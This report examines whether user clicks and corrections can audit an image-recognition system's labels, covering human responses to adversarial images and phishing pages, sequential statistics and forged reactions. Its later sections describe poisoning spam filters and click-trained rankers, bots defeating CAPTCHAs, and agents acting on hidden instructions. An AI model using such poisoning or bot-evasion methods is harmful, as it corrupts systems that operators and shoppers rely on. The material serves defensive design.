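Agreement is above chance throughout, but much weaker than the figure of 90 per cent suggests. None of the 335 participants who chose from 48 labels matched the network on as many as half of the images. Much of the agreement came from a few patterns, including one that looked like a chain-link fence. Dujmović and colleagues also made new patterns resembling television static. People's choices for these patterns matched the network's only as often as guesses would.

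Even if participants had always agreed with the networks, this would not have meant that they were fooled. The digits show this best. Participants saw a handwritten 4 that a network had labelled a 7 after some pixels were changed, and had to guess the network's label. They could not choose 4, so someone who answered "7" had guessed the label correctly without misreading the digit. Zhou and Firestone similarly point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A fixed list of classes gives a network no way to record this difference, and participants who had to pick one of 48 labels could not record it either. So a user may see why a golden blob was labelled a "bagel" and still reject the label.

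Elsayed and colleagues tested whether people also make mistakes on photographs altered to fool image-recognition networks. They blurred the networks' input much as the human eye does, then altered the photographs to fool ten networks at once. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by high-contrast patterns that cut the impression short, and chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog". In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones.

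The alterations might simply have made the pictures harder to see. To test this, the team turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to some photographs. The inverted pattern hardly affected the networks. People were on average more accurate on these pictures than on the ones with the original alterations, so the orientation of the changes mattered as well as their size. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". More than half the time, they chose the class the alteration was aimed at.

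This is good evidence that people share some of networks' weaknesses when they see a picture very briefly. But the effect was small. Dujmović and colleagues note that human accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent, while networks misclassify such pictures with high confidence. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object. A shopper who looks at a picture for one second has about fifteen times as long as Elsayed's participants did, and nothing flashes up afterwards to interrupt.

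People in these experiments never decided whether to accept a single label, the decision a user check relies on. The results suggest that most people with time to look would reject "gibbon" for an altered panda. They provide less evidence about odd patterns and very little about users who already trust the system.

### Phishing pages that evade detectors

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. A page altered to get past an automatic detector must still deceive the visitor, so such pages are a natural test of whether people catch what a machine misses. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a detector that examined a page's code and caught 98 per cent of ordinary phishing pages. They then altered pages until the detector missed them. They also collected real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector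 based on visual similarity.

The 470 participants each judged 15 screenshots. Every participant saw some genuine pages, while half also saw ordinary phishing pages and the other half also saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector.

| Phishing page | Recognised by participants |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Background image added | 50% |
| Row of images added at the bottom | 53% |
| Password visible in the login box | 56% |
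| Spelling mistakes added | 85% |
| Real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Three of the four laboratory changes that defeated the detector did not significantly affect people's ability to recognise phishing pages. The fourth, adding spelling mistakes, made the pages easier to recognise. Real evasive pages were also somewhat easier to spot than ordinary ones. People rarely noticed the other three changes, even when they correctly judged a page to be phishing. Only three of the 89 explanations the team analysed for pages with a new background mentioned the background.

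Participants also mistook 12 to 14 per cent of the genuine pages for phishing. With ordinary phishing pages, a participant's suspicion therefore makes the odds that a page is phishing only about 3.6 times higher. Real visitors would probably do worse, because the participants knew they were looking for fakes.

People who already knew about phishing were only 3.6 percentage points more accurate. Those who visited a company's site at least sometimes did slightly worse on its pages than those who rarely or never went there, with about 16 per cent lower odds of a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains this. One participant, a Wells Fargo customer who had just checked their account, called a fake Wells Fargo page "legitimately legit". Before a shop relies on its most frequent customers to notice mistakes, it should test whether they do.

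### Where people and models go wrong together

Human errors are independent of a model's errors if people are wrong equally often on the items the model gets right and the items it gets wrong. The less independent they are, the less a human reaction adds to the model's output. Independent errors can still be frequent. In the phishing study, people missed 49 per cent of the ordinary pages, nearly all of which the detector would have caught. They missed between 44 and 50 per cent of the pages with one of the three inconspicuous changes. Their errors were therefore close to independent of the detector's, but they missed about half the pages that it missed.

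For photographs with small adversarial changes, human and model errors also seem largely independent when people have time to look. When people see the photograph only very briefly, the errors overlap a little. Blind users, however, often rely mainly on the label itself. Touch gives them some independent evidence, but it can't distinguish two cans of the same size, which a camera can also confuse.

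Rare objects are another likely source of shared errors. A model may have learned from few pictures of an unusual plant, and most users will never have seen the plant.

Newer models may also rely on more of the same parts of an image as people do. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares the parts that people and models rely on when they describe an image. In one example, an older captioning model relied on different parts from people, while Gemini relied on similar ones. Over the years, the mismatch decreased in one of the two image collections tested and stayed about the same in the other. Relying on the same parts may not lead to the same mistakes, but the similarity makes it less safe to assume that findings about older networks, such as those in the adversarial experiments, apply to current models.

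Poor photographs are difficult for both models and people to interpret. Huh and colleagues studied 600 questions from blind users, of which 230 had no clear answer according to most crowd workers, often because the picture was blurred or did not show the object. Gemini abstained on only 14 per cent of these 230 questions, but on 51 per cent when instructed to abstain if necessary.

A shopper who has the handbag in front of them can recognise it however blurred their photograph is. A professional annotator has only the photograph, and may be misled by the same blur as the model. Annotators checking an audit sample should therefore be able to answer "cannot tell", and some of the pictures they mark this way are worth sending back to the people who took them.

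## How many reactions a check needs and what it costs

Users who can recognise a mistake often don't react to it, and others react to correct labels. A single reaction is therefore weak evidence, so a check has to add up many of them. The number it needs depends on how rare errors are and how much users' behaviour differs between wrong and correct labels.

### The weight of one reaction

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a label is wrong once somebody has reacted to it:

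P(wrong | reaction) = P(reaction | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(reaction)

The same rule gives the probability that the label is right. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(reaction) and leaves a simpler rule for the odds, which are the probability that the label is wrong divided by the probability that it is right:

odds after = odds before × P(reaction | wrong) / P(reaction | right)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the number by which a reaction multiplies the odds of an error.

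Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of labels are wrong, and that people click a picture in 10 per cent of its displays if its label is right and in 3 per cent if it is wrong. A missing click then multiplies the odds of an error by a likelihood ratio of 0.97 / 0.90, or 1.078, which raises the probability of an error from 1 per cent to about 1.08 per cent. A click has a ratio of 0.03 / 0.10, or 0.3, and lowers the probability to about 0.3 per cent. The ratio for a missing click is close to the 1.07 from the eye-tracking data on image search, though that figure concerned relevance.

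Corrections are much stronger evidence. If users correct 20 per cent of the wrong labels they see and 1 per cent of the right ones (again illustrative), a correction has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability of an error from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. About five out of six corrections would still be mistaken, because right labels are so much more common than wrong ones.

### Adding up the evidence

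Reactions are independent if, once we know whether a label is right, one person's reaction gives no information about the next person's. Their likelihood ratios can then be multiplied. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, turned this into a procedure that updates the product after every observation and stops as soon as it crosses a threshold.

Suppose the check should flag a label when the probability of an error reaches 90 per cent, which means odds of 9 to 1. If the odds start at 1 to 99, the product of the likelihood ratios has to reach 9 × 99 = 891. Adding is easier than multiplying, so the check can instead add the natural logarithms of the ratios until they reach 6.79, the natural logarithm of 891.

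Each missing click adds 0.075 to the total and each click subtracts 1.204, so one click cancels about 16 missing ones. If nobody clicked at all, the total would reach 6.79 after 91 displays. But people click 3 per cent of the time even when the label is wrong, so the average gain per display is smaller:

0.97 × 0.075 − 0.03 × 1.204 ≈ 0.0365

Dividing 6.79 by 0.0365 gives 186, so the check flags a wrong label after roughly 190 displays on average. Over that many displays, a wrong label gets about six clicks, compared with 19 for a right label.

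With corrections, the average gain per display is 0.2 × 3.00 − 0.8 × 0.213, or about 0.43, so Wald's approximation gives an average of 6.79 / 0.43, or about 16 displays. The exact average is nearly 19, because the approximation assumes that the total stops exactly at the threshold, but a correction adds so much that the total usually ends well past it. About half of all wrong labels reach the threshold within 13 displays, after three corrections.

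An inequality in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential probability ratio test* implies that a right label has at most about a 1 in 891 chance of ever reaching the threshold. In a collection of 10,000 labels, the check would eventually flag all 100 wrong ones and about 11 of the 9,900 right ones. About 90 per cent of the flagged labels would be wrong, as intended.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average than this procedure. In many cases it needs at most half as many observations as a test that fixes the number in advance.

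Finding a wrong label in a large collection takes far more displays than confirming a suspected one. Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, studied the search for a single unusual item among many ordinary ones. With the click rates above, their formula gives a minimum of about 1,400 displays on average to find one wrong label with 90 per cent certainty. More than nine tenths of these displays are of correctly labelled pictures. The minimum rises to about 12,600 if the operator gives every picture the same number of displays. Most of the difference comes from moving on quickly when a picture attracts clicks.

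### Where the arithmetic misleads

If three different people correct a label that nobody else has seen, the probability that the label is wrong is 99 per cent. The probability stays near 17 per cent if one person corrects it three times, because the repeated corrections add little evidence to the first. A check that treats the three corrections as independent would flag the label anyway. Coordinated groups of users deliberately violate the same assumption of independence.

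The calculation also assumes that all correctly labelled pictures have the same click rate, once the operator has allowed for their position on the page, but some are dull and get fewer clicks. Suppose that people click 5 per cent of the correctly labelled pictures only 3 per cent of the time, the same rate as for wrongly labelled ones. The check cannot distinguish the two groups, so it will eventually flag all the dull pictures. In the collection of 10,000, it would flag 495 dull pictures along with the 100 errors, and only about one flag in six would be justified. Waiting for more displays makes this worse, because it gives every dull picture time to reach the threshold.

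Telling a dull picture from a mislabelled one is a more serious problem than collecting the large number of displays a check needs. Enough traffic will supply the displays, but the operator needs some other source of information to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

### From flags to an error rate

Sometimes it is enough to know how many labels are wrong, without knowing which ones. A shop comparing two recognition models can pool the reactions to thousands of pictures, even if each picture gets only a few. But the share of labels that a check flags is not the error rate, because the check misses some errors and flags some correct labels.

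Two quantities describe these failures. Sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that the check flags, and specificity is the share of right labels that it leaves alone. If e is the true error rate, then:

flag rate = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

e = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

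Suppose a check flags 6 per cent of labels and has a sensitivity of 60 per cent. If its specificity is 96 per cent, the estimated error rate is 0.02 / 0.56, or 3.6 per cent. If its specificity is 95 per cent, the estimate is 0.01 / 0.55, or 1.8 per cent. Lowering the specificity by one percentage point roughly halves the estimate because most flags fall on correct labels in both cases. Of the 600 labels flagged out of 10,000, 386 are correct in the first case and 491 in the second.

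At a specificity of 94 per cent the estimate is zero, and below that it is negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is lower than the false-positive rate, and that a negative prevalence is meaningless. In practice, a negative estimate is a sign that the specificity was measured badly.

The formula also fails if the check flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check on a language model's conversations with customers raised no flags in one batch. No correction can recover the true error rate from a signal that is always zero, and the same applies to pictures that nobody looks at.

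### What an audit sample adds

An operator can measure sensitivity and specificity with an audit sample. Annotators carefully label 1,000 pictures chosen at random, and the operator looks up which of the original labels the user check had flagged. In the example with 96 per cent specificity, about 36 of the original labels would be wrong, and the check would have flagged about 21 of them. It would also have flagged about 39 of the 964 correct labels.

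The corrected error rate is still uncertain because the sensitivity, the specificity and the flag rate are all estimates. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) identifies the same three sources of uncertainty in antibody surveys. If the operator has flags for another 100,000 labels, about 80 per cent of the variance (the usual measure of statistical uncertainty) comes from the specificity, about 19 per cent from the sensitivity and about 1 per cent from the flag rate. Ten times as much click data would therefore hardly improve the estimate, but a larger audit sample would help.

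A much simpler method ignores the clicks and uses only the audit sample. The sample contains 36 errors in 1,000 labels, so the error rate is about 3.6 per cent. This estimate is more precise than the one from the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of both sources. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the cheap signal and use the careful labels to measure how far it is off:

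e = flag rate elsewhere − (flag rate in the audit sample − error rate in the audit sample)

If the check flagged 62 of the 1,000 audited labels and 36 of the 1,000 were wrong, the flag rate is 2.6 percentage points higher than the error rate. Subtracting that difference from a flag rate of 6.0 per cent among the other labels gives an estimated error rate of 3.4 per cent. This method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but the audited labels have to be a random sample from the same collection as the others.

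Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images from Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 449 labelled images when they used human labels alone, but 189 when they also used a computer vision model. In a study of deforestation in the Amazon, the number fell from 35 to 21.

Clicks are a poorer guide than these models, and a poor signal can do harm. *PPI++*, a refinement from the same year, addresses the problem that inaccurate predictions can make the result less certain than the careful labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, for the cheap signal:

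e = error rate in the audit sample + λ × (flag rate elsewhere − flag rate in the audit sample)

A weight of 0 leaves out the flags, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, even if the weighted signal is biased.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods for language models that grade other models' answers. It proves that the original prediction-powered method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula unless the signal is perfect. It also proves that when there are only two possible labels, the refined version with the best weight is as precise as any method of this type can be. The table applies the paper's formulas to the illustrative check, with 1,000 audited labels and flags for another 100,000.

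| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Audit sample alone | ±1.15 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | ±2.38 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.42 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight (0.34) | ±1.04 |

The flags help only if they get the right weight, and even then they save only about a fifth of the careful labels the operator would need for the same precision. That saving is for a check that catches 60 per cent of errors, which is better than most click data are likely to allow.

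*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide one budget among several cheap signals and a limited number of careful labels. The method chooses which signals to use for each item, such as a picture, and samples careful labels more often where those signals leave more doubt. A shop could use it to combine free click data with an on-screen question that users answer with a tap.

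An old audit sample may no longer be valid. Suppose a new page design makes people click less, and the check's specificity falls from 96 to 95 per cent while the true error rate stays at 3.6 per cent. The flag rate rises to almost 7 per cent. An operator who still assumes 96 per cent specificity will calculate an error rate of 5.3 per cent and may blame the recognition model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when a language model graded other models. In a test with biology questions, the grader was much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for another. Using the same correction for both led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model was better. The error from such a mismatch grows as sensitivity + specificity − 1 gets smaller, so the risk is especially high for weak signals such as clicks.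 A new recognition model may make different mistakes from the old one, including some that users are less likely to notice. The operator should therefore audit both models before comparing them.

### Exposure and delay

The system shows a wrong label about 190 times before missing clicks reveal the error. That may be acceptable if a cup is labelled as a mug, but not if an app confuses 100 mg of a medicine with 200 mg. In the medicine case, even the five displays it takes on average to get a single correction would be too many.

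The operator can reduce exposure by lowering the threshold. Flagging a label when the probability of an error reaches 50 per cent takes about 126 displays instead of 186, but about half of the flags are then false alarms that somebody has to deal with.

A check that needs 186 displays takes less than three weeks if the picture is shown ten times a day. If the picture is shown once a week, the check takes more than three and a half years, and the shop may have stopped selling the product by then. Corrections would cut that time to about four months.

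Pictures that are rarely shown may never gather enough evidence to check their labels. If a shop shows a picture once a month and nobody clicks it for a year, the probability that its label is wrong rises only from 1 to 2.4 per cent. Waiting longer might not have helped much with most of the unclicked photographs at the Belgian news agency.

A shopper's own photograph gets the fewest reactions, because usually only the shopper sees the result. After a single correction, the probability of an error is only 17 per cent, and there is usually no second user whose reaction could raise it. For such photographs, user signals can help to estimate an error rate or choose cases for review, but they can't reliably show whether a particular label is wrong.

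### What the operator has to record

A sequential test needs to store only one running total for each label, and the operator can delete each reaction after adding it to the total. This would be much better for privacy than keeping a permanent log of what everybody photographed, clicked and bought.

A total of three corrections could come from three people or from one. To discount repeated reactions, the operator has to record who has already reacted, at least for a while, so better protection against double counting requires more information about users. A reasonable compromise might be to keep user identifiers for a few days and only the totals after that, although someone who returns a month later would then count twice.

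When photographs are private, auditing a sample of them may intrude more on users than logging clicks does. However, the audit affects far fewer people, only 1,000 in the example if each picture has a different owner.

Zimmerman and Tran would record actions only with the user's permission. This is the right default, but if people who refuse take different kinds of photographs, an operator who audits only pictures from people who agreed will not learn how often the system is wrong for those who refused.

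### Asking users to help

Explicit feedback reduces the number of displays but takes effort, and it can change what users think of the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested this with 153 participants and a simulated face detector. Each participant saw 90 photographs in three rounds and judged whether the detector had marked the faces correctly. The detector was wrong on 18 of the photographs.

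Some participants also had to correct the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, but had actually prepared all the results by hand. They made accuracy rise from 70 to 90 per cent for some participants, stay at 80 per cent for others and fall from 90 to 70 per cent for the rest.

Participants who gave feedback thought the detector was less accurate and trusted it less than those who only judged the results. This was true on average whether the detector got better or worse. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected feedback to increase trust when accuracy improved. They suspect that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable, and that participants may also have found giving feedback a nuisance.

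The effect was modest, with whether people gave feedback accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Those who gave feedback also had to wait 45 seconds between rounds for a simulated system update, and the delay may have annoyed them. Most importantly, they had to respond to every picture, whereas a shopper can ignore a "wrong result" button. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect system if they could correct it. An optional button may therefore avoid the drawbacks of compulsory feedback.

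Lower trust can be useful, since users may check the system's answers more carefully. It can also affect the signals, because people who expect mistakes may correct more wrong labels and perhaps change more right ones too. The operator would therefore need a new audit sample after introducing a feedback request.

If a million users each spend 1.7 seconds confirming a label, they spend 472 hours in total. To estimate an error rate, it would be far more considerate to ask 1,000 randomly chosen users, who would need less than half an hour in total, though some would ignore the question.

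### Paying people to look

*Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) reports that paid workers took 1.7 seconds to decide whether a picture showed a given thing, such as a barking dog. A majority vote of three workers therefore took 5.1 seconds of work per picture. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, three votes on each of 1,000 pictures would cost about $28, excluding fees and administration.

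Krishna and colleagues also developed a faster method. Workers watched pictures flash past at ten a second and pressed a key when they saw a picture of the right kind. Combining the delayed keypresses of five workers gave the same precision of 97 per cent with half a second of work per picture. The researchers accepted that the method would miss some pictures. Missing some is fine when collecting examples of dogs, but in an audit sample it would distort the estimate of the error rate.

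Workers who see the system's label may simply agree with it. In *Beyond Active Learning*, Beck, Killamsetty and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to label images using suggestions that were right half the time. Correcting a wrong suggestion generally took three to four times as long as confirming a right one, and the researchers assume that labelling from scratch takes as long as correcting. Hiding the system's label would therefore raise the cost of the audit sample from $28 to roughly $100, which seems a fair price for independent answers.

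Expert knowledge costs much more. Beck and colleagues mention that radiologists can charge well over $100 an hour. If three of them spent a minute on each of 1,000 scans, the bill would be at least $5,000. Ordinary users couldn't replace the radiologists, however, because they can't read the scans.

For a small catalogue, paid verification is clearly better than waiting for clicks. Three workers could check each of 10,000 labels for about $280 and find most of the 100 errors, at around $3 per error, before any shopper saw them. For 100 million pictures the same procedure would cost about $2.8 million, so user signals become an attractive way to choose which pictures to check.

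In the earlier example of the shoppers' photographs, 1 per cent of labels are wrong and one user reacts to each label. If the workers check only labels that a shopper has corrected, they look at six photographs for every error they find, which takes about 30 seconds and costs 17 cents. But shoppers correct only a fifth of the wrong labels. The workers never see the rest, and the operator needs a random audit sample to find out how many there are.

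## Manipulated clicks and feedback loops

Paying workers to follow up shoppers' corrections makes sense only if the corrections are genuine. A fake reaction can look like a genuine one in a log, and if a check adds up evidence, each fake raises its confidence score. Honest reactions can also cause problems once a system trains on them, because the training changes what people see and therefore what they click next.

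### Why people forge reactions

Some people fake reactions to promote a picture, some to have a correctly labelled picture removed, and some to teach the system a wrong label. A seller can click a picture of a sand bucket from many accounts to keep it among the handbags. A competitor can report a real handbag as wrongly labelled. Someone who repeatedly relabels photographs of handbags as "buckets" may be trying to change how the model labels future pictures.

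Promotion keeps a false positive on the page, where honest users can object to it. Removal creates a false negative, which users can't see and so can't undo. Teaching a wrong label is potentially the most harmful, because the error can spread to pictures the attacker never touched.

Manipulating these checks takes few forgeries. In the earlier illustrative check based on clicks, one fake click cancels the evidence against a wrong label from about 33 genuine displays. If somebody adds fake clicks slightly more often than that, the check may never flag the label. In the version based on corrections, anyone with three accounts can get a correct label flagged. If the system removes flagged pictures automatically, they can use this to take a competitor's handbag off the page.

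Google has faced such attempts in other products. Bursztein, who led its anti-abuse research, described several in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam" to shift the boundary Gmail's filter had learned between spam and legitimate mail. Google counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. In 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. Bursztein also showed a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, and advised designers to assume that somebody will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users.

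The account does not include how far the attempts on Gmail moved the filter. Image labels are also easier to check than app ratings, because an annotator can usually settle a dispute by looking at the picture, while there is no such test for whether an app deserves one star.

Research on spam filters suggests that an attacker can do damage by manipulating a small share of the data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A more focused attack kept victims from receiving particular emails, and a competitor might similarly want to hide a particular handbag.

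For a rare class, an attacker may need only a few clicks to control far more than 1 per cent of the data. At the Belgian news agency, exact queries for "tennis" led to clicks on only six pictures, all of them correct. Fake clicks on six pictures that did not show tennis would have cut the precision of those labels to 50 per cent.

Several papers study the same problem in systems that learn to rank search results from clicks. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023) simulates attackers who click irrelevant documents and continue to the end of the list, which is fairly conspicuous behaviour. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023), the attacker makes no more clicks than a normal user could, so a limit on clicks per page would not detect the attack.

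*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (2023) examines how an attacker can promote one chosen item that users like less than others. In both this paper and the study of stochastic click models, the attacker can alter genuine users' clicks before the system receives them. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because someone who hires a click farm can only add clicks.

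### Clicks that no person made

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs to block automated clicks. These are tests that people are supposed to pass and programs to fail, such as picking out all the squares of a photograph that show a traffic light. Image CAPTCHAs rely on programs being bad at image recognition, so they may be poorly suited to protecting an image recognition system.

Image CAPTCHAs no longer work well for telling people from bots. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports that free vision models running on ordinary computers passed 92.6 per cent of 500 real sessions with Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service. The benchmark *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) left out static image-classification puzzles because even simple classifiers can solve them. People succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time on its newer, interactive puzzles, and the AI agents of May 2025 did far worse.

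That gap has since narrowed, at least on other puzzles. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google passed 57 and 60 per cent of a mixed set of CAPTCHAs, and a model trained for the task passed 84 per cent. Passing a CAPTCHA is no evidence that a visitor is human once programs pass as often as people do.

How much this matters depends on how many of the visitors in a log are programs. The published figures differ widely, largely because they count different things:

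- Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at more than 53 per cent of all web traffic in 2025, up from 51 per cent the year before.
- Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites the internet company Cloudflare, which found that bots made 57.5 per cent of webpage requests in June 2026.
- Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days. Bots made up 44 per cent of them, and AI agents that browse on somebody's behalf made up 0.2 per cent.

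A program that fetches a thousand pages makes a thousand requests but may be a single visitor, so programs' share of requests can greatly overstate their share of visitors. IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026) reports that a panel of experts was similarly cautious about the Cloudflare figure. Many bots also just copy pages and never click a picture, so programs that behave like customers are a greater concern for a user check. Among the visitors that Packer's service did not classify as bots, about one in 300 was an AI agent. Packer's company sells agent detection, so it had no commercial reason to report such a low number.

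The number is rising fast, though. According to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), agent traffic on its customers' sites grew by 7,851 per cent in 2025, from a very low base. That December, it was still only 1.7 per cent of AI-driven traffic, most of which came from programs collecting data. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can run its own browser and buy things. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that HUMAN measured 2.6 times as much agent traffic in October as in September, and about eight times as much as in August.

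A rival security firm, DataDome, found slower growth, at 41.5 per cent for the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). The two firms protect different sites, and Muse was available for only the last few weeks of that quarter.

Agents mostly visit the pages where a shop would collect its user signals. In HUMAN's October data, 85 per cent of agents' requests were for product and search pages, and only 1.9 per cent reached the checkout. Purchases may therefore be less affected than clicks for now, although the number of checkout requests roughly doubled in a month.

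In the worst case, agents would click every picture whatever its label. They would then have the same effect as the forged clicks above, and the illustrative check would stop working reliably once they made up about 3 per cent of visitors. If their share grew from one in 300 at October's pace, it would pass that level within three months. One month's growth is a poor basis for a forecast, and real agents are more selective, but an operator should at least measure their share before relying on clicks.

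### What an agent's click is worth

An agent's click may be honest. If a shopper asks an agent to find the bag in a photograph, the agent may look at the results and pick the handbag rather than the bucket. Its click is a second model's classification of the picture, which has some value, but if the agent and the shop use similar models, both may make the same mistake. If the agent chose by product title instead, its click is not evidence about the picture.

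In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) make the more general objection that nobody can tell from a single action whether an agent or its operator chose it. The agent acts on private instructions, and any action it takes could have come from a hidden instruction, so they conclude that better detection tools won't solve the problem.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn what users prefer. It seems less serious for checking a label. Shoppers also have private reasons for clicking, and what matters is whether the agent examined and recognised the picture.

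Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured how unreliable agents affect a model of clicking. They used data from Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents, and treated upvotes as clicks. They sorted accounts by signals such as a verified email address and a reputation score, then replaced well-validated accounts with poorly validated ones in the training data. When poorly validated accounts supplied half the data, the model's AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen upvoted item above one without an upvote, so guessing scores 0.5.

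Zerhoudi and colleagues describe this as a fall of 8.5 per cent, but the model lost almost 40 per cent of its advantage over guessing. The result comes from 12 days on a site without human users, so the effect could be quite different in size in a shop.

*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), another study of Moltbook, warns that undetected agents could also distort evaluation and lead a company to choose the wrong model. It suggests identifying agents and excluding them from both training and evaluation.

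Some agents can make this easy by identifying themselves with a cryptographic signature, and Cloudflare has a system for such signatures. A name without a signature is not enough. HUMAN found that a significant portion of the requests made under the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity came from elsewhere.

If an agent doesn't identify itself, an operator has to look at its behaviour. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that two measurements of mouse use were enough to catch every agent in the tests, including those that tried to look human, with very few false alarms. But people on phones have no mouse. Blind people who navigate by keyboard don't move one either, so a shop should make sure that such a filter doesn't discard their corrections.

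False alarms can be common outside the laboratory. Osmonbekov cites a study from the University of Bamberg in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7 to 15 per cent of real traffic. For a user check, it would be better to let suspicious visitors shop normally and give their reactions less weight.

### Making forgery expensive

The simplest countermeasure is a rate limit, which caps how many reactions the system accepts from one account or internet address. Bursztein also suggests giving each report less weight as an account sends more of them. If an account's second report counts half as much as its first, its third a third as much, and so on, 100 reports from one account count as only about 5, while single reports from 100 accounts still count as 100. Such limits encourage attackers to get more accounts, and Bursztein notes that black markets sell accounts.

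Weighting users by their past accuracy makes each new fake account less useful to attackers. In the earlier example, three newcomers got a wrong name accepted until a botanist with 100 species voted for the right one. Under Pl@ntNet's formula, attackers would need 26 new accounts to keep the wrong name above the required 70 per cent after the botanist's vote, but only five to stop the botanist's name from reaching 70 per cent.

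Attackers can also earn a good reputation and then misuse it. An account needs eight species before it can get a name accepted on its own, and all eight can be common flowers. An operator can make this harder by giving credit only for pictures that annotators have already labelled, without telling users which pictures these are. An attacker would then have to label many pictures correctly first, and those labels would be of some use to the operator.

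Any reputation system puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A shopper who visits once and correctly reports a bucket among the handbags has no history, so the system will give the report little weight.

Limiting what a user's reaction can do by itself also helps. Bursztein advises against any direct loop from feedback to penalties. In a shop, a flag could send the picture to three paid annotators instead of removing it, so a malicious report would not automatically hide a competitor's product. At the wage used earlier, this check would cost between three and ten cents.

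Bursztein warns against punishing the owner of a picture that has hundreds of fake likes, because attackers have often boosted other people's content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users into trouble. An operator can instead ignore the fake likes and leave the picture where it is.

Forgeries that get through all this can still enter the training data. Bursztein recommends running a new model alongside the old one on the same traffic to measure how much has changed. He also proposes a "golden dataset", a carefully chosen set of examples that every new model must classify correctly before launch. An audit sample can serve a similar purpose if the operator holds it back from training and takes the correct labels from annotators rather than users.

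A random audit can reveal widespread damage but can easily miss a focused attack. If someone forges the labels of 50 pictures in a catalogue of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them. The operator should therefore also inspect pictures that suddenly attract many reactions, but leave these extra checks out of the estimate of the overall error rate.

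### Loops without an attacker

A system that trains on clicks can go wrong even if every click is honest. Suppose a shop's model has labelled some straw baskets "handbag", and they make up 10 per cent of the pictures shown under that label. Shoppers find the baskets pretty and click on 12 per cent of those they see, compared with 8 per cent of the real handbags.

The system counts each click as confirmation of the label. After every round of 10,000 displays, it divides the next round's displays between baskets and handbags in proportion to their clicks. These numbers are illustrative.

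| Round | Baskets displayed | Clicks on baskets | Clicks on handbags | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 720 | 8.4% |
| 2 | 1,429 | 171 | 686 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 240 | 640 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 2,727 | 327 | 582 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 3,600 | 432 | 512 | 9.4% |
| 6 | 4,576 | 549 | 434 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 5,586 | 670 | 353 | 10.2% |

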